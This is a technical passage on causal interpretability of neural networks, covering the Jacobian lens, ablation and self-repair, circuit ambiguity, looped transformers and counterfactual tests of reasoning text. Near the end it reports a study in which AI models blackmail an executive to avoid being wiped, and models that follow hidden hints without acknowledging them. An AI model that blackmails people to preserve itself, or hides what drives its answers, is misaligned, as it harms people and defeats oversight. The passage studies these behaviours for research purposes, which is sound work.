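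Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search in 2023 to find such combinations automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable. The search starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activity and treats the rotated coordinates as neurons. It swaps some of these coordinates between inputs, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

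A rotation can separate the sum from the difference in the example, but not variables that the network combines nonlinearly. The search also tests only the algorithm that the researcher proposes, so a high score doesn't rule out others she hasn't thought of.

### Attribution graphs

Networks can also store more features than they have neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If only A is present, the activity measures 1 along A's arrow and −0.5 along the others, so later neurons that ignore negative values can still read the features correctly. This works well when few features are present at once. But neither neuron represents only one feature, so silencing the neuron on the horizontal axis erases A and also weakens B and C by a quarter.

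Researchers look for such directions by training a second network on the activity of the first. The second network rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features of different strengths, plus an error for whatever the features don't capture. An attribution graph shows how these features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers typically calculate the weight of an arrow from an earlier feature to a later one by estimating how strongly a slight change in the earlier feature would affect the later one, then multiplying this by the earlier feature's strength.

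Researchers draw the graph without intervening on the model. Its arrows predict what interventions would do, and to test these predictions, researchers have to change the features and rerun the model. The predictions can fail when a small change has a different effect from a large one. For example, suppose a neuron's output can't exceed 1 and two features each supply an input of 1. Slightly weakening either feature has no effect, so both arrows get a weight of zero, although removing both features would reduce the neuron's output to zero.

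The graphs also usually hold fixed where each head attends, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended there. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) add in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that such a graph identifies the causes of an output in one context, but not what a pattern of activity generally makes a model likely to output. They developed a tool to identify these general effects.

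### Swapping an unspoken thought

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of their experiments on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculated how a small change in the residual stream at each layer would affect the final layer, at the same token position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses.

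Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions at every position and left the rest of the activity unchanged. For example, activity of 4 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would become 0.5 and 4. After the swap, the model answered "6".

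They repeated this with 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the directions for the answers, to test whether the "spider" direction could already contain some of the answer "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which fits a chain in which the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves the number of legs.

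They also checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activity. Without using the lens, they estimated how the model represents the intermediate concept on 90 prompts by averaging its activity over different prompts that imply that concept. They split this representation into a part built from the lens directions and a remainder. The lens part made up only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the activity along the relevant lens directions at its normal values, so most of the remainder's effect passes through those directions.

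The same swap can affect many later computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and it failed most often when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens.

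Other computations do not depend on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. After they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in its language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about as often in both tasks, so its presence alone did not reveal whether the model was using it.

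Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model has something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

The amount of activity along the "spider" direction supervenes on a layer's activity at that moment and affects later layers. This is ordinary causation described with a well-chosen variable, as when the average dial setting warms two rooms. The experiments don't involve a whole governing its parts, although the word "workspace" can suggest this.

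Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. His comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing, but suspects that some detailed findings have other explanations or won't hold for other models. In practice, he expects the lens to miss some important things and produce many false alarms. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, point out that loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace and that the model largely lacks such activity.

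The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. The 30% of swaps that failed on Sonnet 4.5 may have failed because the lens couldn't isolate the concept, or because the model reached its answer without using the directions the lens identifies. The experiments show that an unspoken step often causes the answer, but they don't identify every cause of any answer.

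### When later layers compensate

Researchers often remove, or ablate, a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then see what changes. Ablation resembles silencing neurons and has a similar problem.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. They found that another layer often compensated, and named the effect after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grew new heads to replace any that were cut off. The effect appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and would have given the model practice at working without them.

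They explain the effect with a small causal model. An input u sets x = u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is the contribution of a later component. There are two simple ways for an ablation that sets x to 0 to leave y unchanged:

- **Erasure.** If f = −x, the later component always cancels the earlier one, and y is 0 whatever x is.
- **Self-repair.** If f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise, the later component does nothing until someone interferes with x, and then it supplies what is missing.

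In the self-repair case with u = 5, y is 5 before and after the ablation. A researcher who looked only at y would conclude that x does nothing, although x normally supplies the whole output.

Compensation is usually partial. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. A later MLP responds to the head by subtracting 1, and a backup head adds 1.2 only if the first head is missing. Removing the first head takes away 3, but it also removes the MLP's subtraction of 1 and makes the backup add 1.2, so the score falls by only 0.8. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, and removing both heads lowers the score by 2.

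The researcher can measure the first head's direct effect by removing it while holding all later components at their normal values. The score then falls by 3. Both 3 and 0.8 are correct. The head contributes 3 directly in normal operation, and the model does 0.8 worse without it. A feedback loop also gave two correct answers, depending on whether the experimenter let it respond, but the same thing happens without a loop if a later component responds to an earlier one.

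Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text instead of one narrow task. Later components usually restored only part of the lost effect. The amount restored varied a lot from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the loss.

Some of the repair comes from a routine rescaling step, which does not require any component to detect that a head is missing. Before a transformer calculates its scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If a head contributes a vector of length 3 at right angles to everything else, and the rest has length 4, the total length is 5. Removing the head shortens the stream to 4, so the rescaling makes all the remaining contributions 25% larger, including any that favour the correct answer.

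A related effect occurs without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, the additions from adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or similar. This is a sizeable effect, because the similarity between two random vectors of 4,096 numbers would rarely differ from 0 by more than 0.05.

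The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. In the open model OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues also intervened, because correlation alone would not show that one layer responds to the previous one. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. That layer cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced a smaller set. The researchers suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context.

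If two layers add vectors of equal length with a similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of what the first added. Removing the first layer would also remove this cancellation, so the ablation would understate the layer's contribution by a fifth. Cancellation can also leave a feature found in one layer partly gone by the next, so finding the feature does not prove that it affects the output.

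### The non-linear representation dilemma

Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activity before swapping parts of it. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, and some networks do seem to store information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any one-to-one map. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

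- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activity in that layer would produce that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
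- The network solves the task.

The result applies only to interventions that insert values that some input, or some earlier intervention of this kind, could produce. Researchers use the same restriction in practice.

With such a map, the digit-adding network can pass the test even if it never calculates a + b. Suppose the map labels the activity for (1, 2, 3) with "S = 3, input (1, 2, 3)" and the activity for (4, 5, 7) with "S = 9, input (4, 5, 7)". Replacing the first S with the second gives the label "S = 9, input (1, 2, 3)", which no input produces. Whoever builds the map can therefore assign this label to any unused pattern of activity, including one that makes the network output 12. The network then passes because the map's builder did the addition.

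The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that even a rock implements every finite computation if we can choose how to label its states. Critics replied that a genuine implementation must also give the right results in circumstances that didn't occur. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself, because a sufficiently flexible map can meet it for every intervention in the test.

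Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps from data. They first trained a small three-layer network to over 99% accuracy on the earlier task about two pairs of shapes, using vectors in place of the shapes. With rotations, the match to an algorithm that checks each pair separately got much worse in the third layer. Nonlinear maps gave a nearly perfect match in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network checks the pairs. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

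An algorithm that copies the first vector and calculates everything else later did not match, scoring about 50% with all the maps, roughly what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues think their learned maps were too small to capture the algorithm, since the network does seem to retain the first vector.

The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when the models' weights were still random.

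These models don't meet the theorem's last assumption, since they can't do the task. The maps can still succeed because the test is scored on runs with an intervention, in which the map helps determine the activity the rest of the network receives.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, but if they allow any map, a perfect match is uninformative. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

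Restricting the maps to rotations doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a model in which one direction controls whether a verb is singular or plural, and adds a neuron that affects nothing. Suppose this neuron is 3 for a female subject and −3 for a male one, and activity along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. An experimenter takes a sentence with a singular male subject and replaces its activity along a line halfway between the neuron's direction and the number direction with the activity from a sentence with a singular female subject. This adds 3 to both quantities. Activity along the number direction goes from −1 to 2, and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb, although the model contains no such connection.

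A better reply is that a map should work in cases it wasn't fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it matched poorly. A map that had only memorised which activity produces which answer would fail in the same way. But their maps often worked on new examples of the same kind, so a simple split into training and test data isn't a strict enough check.

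Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, defend a view that supports this reply. They treat computational explanations as causal explanations, which should identify what makes a difference to the outcome and show what would have happened otherwise. They think the best way to pursue the debate over which computations a system implements is to ask about generalisation and prediction. A map that must be refitted for each new set of names can't predict what will happen with untried names, so it explains very little, however well it matches the old ones.

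Researchers can also test a map on an untrained, random network. If the map works as well there as on a trained network, its success isn't evidence of what training produced. In the largest Pythia model, a nonlinear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, whereas the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. That favours the linear map, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

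The dilemma mainly affects methods that learn a map. Patching an attention head with its own value from another input requires no learned map, so a map can't be performing the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Patching can still mislead when other components duplicate the head's function or compensate for the change, but these problems arise from the network itself.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

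Researchers often summarise their findings as a circuit, the part of a network's causal graph that produces a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that many behaviours depend on how components in different layers interact, so a list of features isn't enough to explain them. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour persists.

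More than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour. If a calculation has ten steps and the network has two interchangeable neurons for each, any circuit with one neuron from each pair will work. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activity. Larger networks may be more constrained because they have to do many tasks at once, but they also have more room for duplicates.

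Having 1,024 circuits is harmless, because they all describe the same ten steps, each with a spare neuron. Rival algorithms are a more serious problem, because they can predict different results for interventions that nobody has tried. Researchers can try to tell them apart by looking for an intervention where the predictions differ, as with the inputs that distinguished a + b from b + c. If two algorithms predict the same result for every possible intervention on the network, they may differ only as descriptions.

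We can know which algorithm a network implements without knowing where it represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a detailed model and a simplified one can agree exactly under matching interventions without revealing these locations. Constructive abstraction specifies them by assigning each variable its own group of neurons. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same two models can be aligned in more than one way.

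A network may also use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. Suppose it answers half of a set of questions through head A and the other half through head B. Removing either head lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 50%. A researcher who looks only at average accuracy will put both heads in a single circuit, even though the network uses only one of them for any given question.

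*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that this happens in practice. Circuits found using different versions of the same task sometimes shared few connections and poorly reproduced the model's behaviour on each other's examples. The proposed method groups examples that the model seems to process similarly, then looks for a circuit for each group. The groups are only hypotheses about the mechanisms, so the next step is to test whether each circuit works better on its own group than on the others.

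## Neural networks that contain loops

A transformer's forward pass never leads back to where it started, but many networks feed their results back into themselves. We can sort these loops by what returns:

| What returns | One trip round the loop | What an experimenter can set |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden state of a recurrent network, which is the list of its units' activity levels | One time step | The state or the input at any step |
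| The activations of a looped transformer, which uses the same layers repeatedly | One pass through those layers, before the model chooses a token | The activations at any position after any pass |
| The tokens that a language model has written | One forward pass, which ends with a new token | Any written word or sentence, and the activations within a pass |

Unrolled in time, all three are chains. Every step uses the same weights, so changing a weight affects all the steps, while changing the activity at one step affects only what comes after it. (Training is a slower loop, in which a network's errors change its weights, but the weights stay fixed once training ends.)

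Tokens carry much less information back than activations do. If a model chooses from 65,536 tokens, each choice conveys at most 16 bits. Later positions can also read the activations at earlier ones, but anyone with the text and the weights can recalculate them. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that written reasoning also takes up more and more of the model's context, whereas reusing layers takes up none.

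### Fixed points in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, a signal followed from unit to unit soon comes back to where it began. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, therefore analysed the motion of the whole state instead. Their method has four steps:

1. For any state x, use the network's equations to calculate its rate of change, F(x), and define q(x) = ½|F(x)|². This is zero only if the state doesn't change.
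2. Start from many states that the network passes through during its task, and have a computer search from each for a state where q is zero or very small. The first kind is a fixed point and the second a slow point.
3. Linearise the equations around each of these points. A small deviation δ then changes at the rate Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of F.
4. Find the directions in which a deviation only grows or shrinks. A negative rate means that it decays, a positive rate that it grows, and a rate near zero that it persists. (Some deviations also rotate, which shows up as complex rates.)

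Suppose that each variable in the earlier tanh loop moves gradually towards the value its equation gives, so that dx/dt = tanh(2y) − x and dy/dt = tanh(2x) − y. Near the origin, tanh(2x) is about 2x and tanh(2y) is about 2y, so the sum x + y grows at a rate of 1 while the difference x − y shrinks at a rate of 3. The origin is therefore a saddle, a point with both stable and unstable directions. If x starts at 0.3 and y at −0.2, the difference dies away, the small positive sum grows, and both variables settle at 0.96, so the loop retains only the sign of the initial sum.

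Running a network finds only the stable points, and running it backwards finds only the points that are unstable in every direction. Finding saddles requires the search in step 2.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input was usually zero but occasionally sent a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two, so the network had to hold one of eight possible memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

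To see whether the saddles mattered, Sussillo and Barak took a pulse that switched one memory to another and varied its size from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle before it fell back, until a large enough pulse carried it past the saddle to the new memory. Training the network on the task had produced these attractors and saddles without anyone designing them.

The method even worked for a network whose activity never settles. The network had 200 units and produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. Each oscillation circled a fixed point without coming near it, yet the rotation speed predicted by the linearised equations closely matched the actual frequency.

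### How an attractor explains behaviour

The second output is still +1 long after its last pulse because the pulse carried the state past a saddle, and from anywhere nearby on the other side the network returns to the same resting state, which is an attractor. A much weaker pulse would have left the old memory in place. This explanation is better than a list of which units excited which others at every moment since the pulse. The list would be true, but it would be enormous, and a little noise would change most of it.

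*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. Explaining one network's behaviour by a chain of units would then fail for the next network, while an explanation based on attractors would hold for both.

In terms of causal abstraction, the eight memories form a simplified model with three variables, one for each bit. That model works only for pulses that are clearly large or small and far enough apart for the network to settle. If a pulse leaves the state near a saddle, the three bits are not enough to predict which way the state will go.

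The arrangement of fixed points varies with the task. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative typically have a line of stable fixed points. The state moves along this line as the network reads, and its position on the line persists, so the network can add up evidence. Deviations from the line decay.

A fixed point can also move while a network runs. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that classifies images over a series of steps called ticks. The network's fixed point, the state where it would come to rest, is different at each tick. The network's actual state follows one tick behind, almost exactly where the fixed point was at the previous tick.

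In the same analysis, an untrained version of the network, used as a control, also had stable fixed points. Their stability therefore comes from the architecture and is not evidence of learning. Where the fixed point moves as the network processes an image is more likely to show what the network learned.

### Transformers that reuse their layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers first convert the text into a list of numbers e for each position. The model then fills a state s₀ with random numbers and passes it repeatedly through a block of four layers:

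sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

The block receives e again on every pass, so the text keeps influencing the state. Two final layers turn the last state into scores for the next token. The number of passes varied randomly during training and averaged about 32. With 32 passes, the model applies its eight layers a total of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 times.

After training on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved about 10% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 2% for a model without loops trained the same way. The loops also give Huginn far more computation per token, so the comparison shows that looping helped, but not that it works better than using the same computation for more layers.

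Geiping and colleagues then ran the loop 128 times and plotted the state at selected tokens. Many states settled at a fixed point. Some, including the state at the "3" in a question about a three-egg omelette, circled in what the researchers call orbits. Others, called sliders, drifted steadily in one direction. The state at a given token showed the same kind of motion whichever random state it started from, so Huginn's long-run behavior, unlike the tanh loop's, doesn't seem to depend on where it starts.

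These plots made orbits look more important than they are. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified every token in the test questions from the same set of maths problems. In Huginn, only about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. The figure rose to 0.14% when they added the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but such tokens were rare at every threshold they tried.

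Two other looped models, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops, settled quickly, as Huginn did. A third, Ouro, kept drifting and had not reached a fixed point after 128 passes.

A model that settles can still go through a cycle within each pass. For example, a block might have one layer that halves its input and a second that adds 3. If the input starts at 0, the state after the second layer is 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6, while the state after the first layer approaches 3. Once both have settled, the number alternates between 3 and 6 within each pass, but nothing changes from one pass to the next. Blayney and colleagues found this pattern in the models that settled. Each layer had its own fixed point, and each attention head attended to roughly the same places on every pass.

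Whether a model settles depends largely on its design. In randomly initialised models, the state was unstable in every version that didn't receive the text again on each pass. Receiving it made most versions stable, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps. The equation x(t+1) = ρx(t) + e, where e is the repeated input, shows part of the reason. With ρ = 0.25 and e = 3, the state goes 3, 3.75, 3.94 and settles at 4. With ρ = 1 and the same e, it goes 3, 6, 9 and keeps growing.

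Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small models that differed only in ρ, using at most 16 passes. The model with ρ = 0.25 behaved consistently for up to 128 passes. In the model with ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the number of passes used in training. This is good evidence that stability lets a model run for more passes than it did in training. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling down is a good way to reason.

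### What a settled loop can hide

In a looped transformer, the common test of skipping a step to see whether it matters can be very misleading. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained 64 small models that answered perfectly on inputs of the training length. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. In all 50 models that solved enough of the longer inputs to be tested, skipping one pass through the loop never made a correct answer wrong.

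Suppose a model has to work out, for each position in a string of eight binary digits, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. It solves one more position on each pass, and it runs for 12 passes. Skipping the tenth pass changes nothing, because the model has already finished. Skipping the third delays the work by one pass, but the model still finishes by the ninth. Someone who skipped the passes one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though the model needs at least eight passes to finish.

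Zhang and colleagues recommend examining the early passes instead and recording when the answer at each position reaches its final value. On tasks that require combining a series of symbols in order, the models solved positions from left to right at a steady rate. Models trained with as many passes as positions solved one position per pass, and those trained with half as many passes solved two per pass.

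They confirmed this by replacing the state at one position after one pass and letting the model continue. The damage spread to later positions that the model hadn't yet solved, but not to those it had. One of the four models they tested this way restored the correct value at the altered position within a pass, while the other three almost never recovered it. A loop therefore doesn't guarantee self-repair, nor is one necessary, as the previous section's examples show.

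These models have at most 25 million parameters, and Huginn may work differently. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a Huginn token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% on each further pass. Later tokens often settled before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with how long it took to settle. So the calculation doesn't seem to move steadily from left to right, though a token's state can keep changing after the answer it encodes is fixed.

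### Testing sentences in written reasoning

Reasoning inside a looped block leaves no text for people to check, and Blayney and colleagues warn that this makes such models harder to control. Written reasoning is easier to read and edit. To test whether a written step affects the answer, *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces the step with one that contradicts it and has the model rewrite everything that follows. In Pearl's notation, the replacement is do(sₖ = s′ₖ), where sₖ is the original step and s′ₖ is the contradictory one.

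In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) replaced sentences in a reasoning model's solutions with alternatives the model itself generated. They took 20 solutions to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that the second set began with a new sentence. From the second set, they kept only the continuations whose new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, then compared the final answers from the two sets. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than sentences that did calculations.

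Bogdan and colleagues got a different result with an older test, in which they stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. In that test, calculations mattered most. For example, a model that plans to convert a number to binary will probably answer wrong if it is stopped before the conversion, so the conversion looks crucial. But once the model has written the plan, it does the conversion in nearly every continuation, so the plan is what changes the outcome. Both results can be right because the two tests measure different things.

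Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence while keeping the later text the same, and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. This isolates the sentence's direct effect, whereas rewriting the later text also includes effects that pass through other sentences. The two measures correlated only modestly, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because they measure different things, but blocking attention also puts the model in a condition that did not occur in its training.

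### Why deletion understates a sentence's influence

A model can rewrite an idea that someone has deleted from its reasoning, which makes the idea's effect hard to measure by deletion. Suppose the model gives a certain answer 90% of the time when the idea appears anywhere in its reasoning and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If someone deletes the idea and the model brings it back in 80% of continuations, the answer still appears in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76% of them. The idea then seems to make a difference of only 14 percentage points, when it actually makes a difference of 70.

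Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling whenever the idea came back. They defined an idea's resilience as the number of attempts needed to get rid of it. They then measured how the outcome changed in continuations where the idea never returned.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a fictional scenario in which an AI model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. In four reasoning models, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out self-preservation as an influence, since a model's activations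 may contain something that doesn't appear in its text.

Continuations in which an idea never returns may also differ in other ways, for example because the model happened to change the subject. The method selects these continuations rather than intervening to keep the idea out, so those other differences may account for part of the measured effect.

An idea can also survive deletion because it appears elsewhere in the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step while leaving the rest in place revealed little. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the right answer from the other steps.

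Experiments that insert handwritten sentences can also wrongly suggest that a model's written reasoning has little influence. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other contexts had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or soon overrode text that didn't fit what it had been writing.

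### Influences that the text doesn't mention

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer without revealing what influenced the model. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, supplied the first part of the model's reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

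The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the old reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices, which then influenced the answer through the text. For instance, the models wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint, which suggests that they reconsidered less.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, locate such influences by cutting the loop. They keep the response fixed, change the prompt, and compare the probabilities the model gives to the next token at each point. Because the response is the same under both prompts, any difference at a given token comes directly from the prompt, not from earlier words that the prompt had changed. They used this method to study how a suggestion affects reasoning that never acknowledges it. It measures the prompt's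 direct effect at each step, while Macar and colleagues' method shows how these effects add up as the model's output is fed back to it.

### Whether any of these loops connects levels

In recurrent networks and looped transformers, activations affect later activations, so the loops run within one level. An attractor describes how the whole state moves. Saying that it pulled the state back summarizes how the units affected one another, just as saying that synchrony sped up an oscillator summarizes how the other oscillators affected it.

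Written tokens are a harder case. The activations determine a probability for each token, but the token is usually sampled at random from those probabilities, so identical activations can produce different words. The text therefore doesn't supervene on the activations. An experimenter can test both directions of the loop by changing a word and measuring later activations, or by changing activations and measuring later words. One could reasonably say that this loop connects two levels, as Pessoa does for a neuron's voltage and its ion channels. But the text isn't made of activations, so it isn't a whole acting on its parts.

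A plan that runs through several sentences is a better candidate for a whole, because it is made of tokens and affects which tokens come next. However, those later tokens aren't yet part of the plan when it affects them, and the tokens that express the plan already account for its effect. Researchers can test whether the later steps depend on the plan's meaning or its exact wording by substituting paraphrases and checking whether those steps stay the same. Bogdan and Macar's two studies used a similarity score to decide when sentences had the same meaning, so they assumed that wording matters little and didn't test it.
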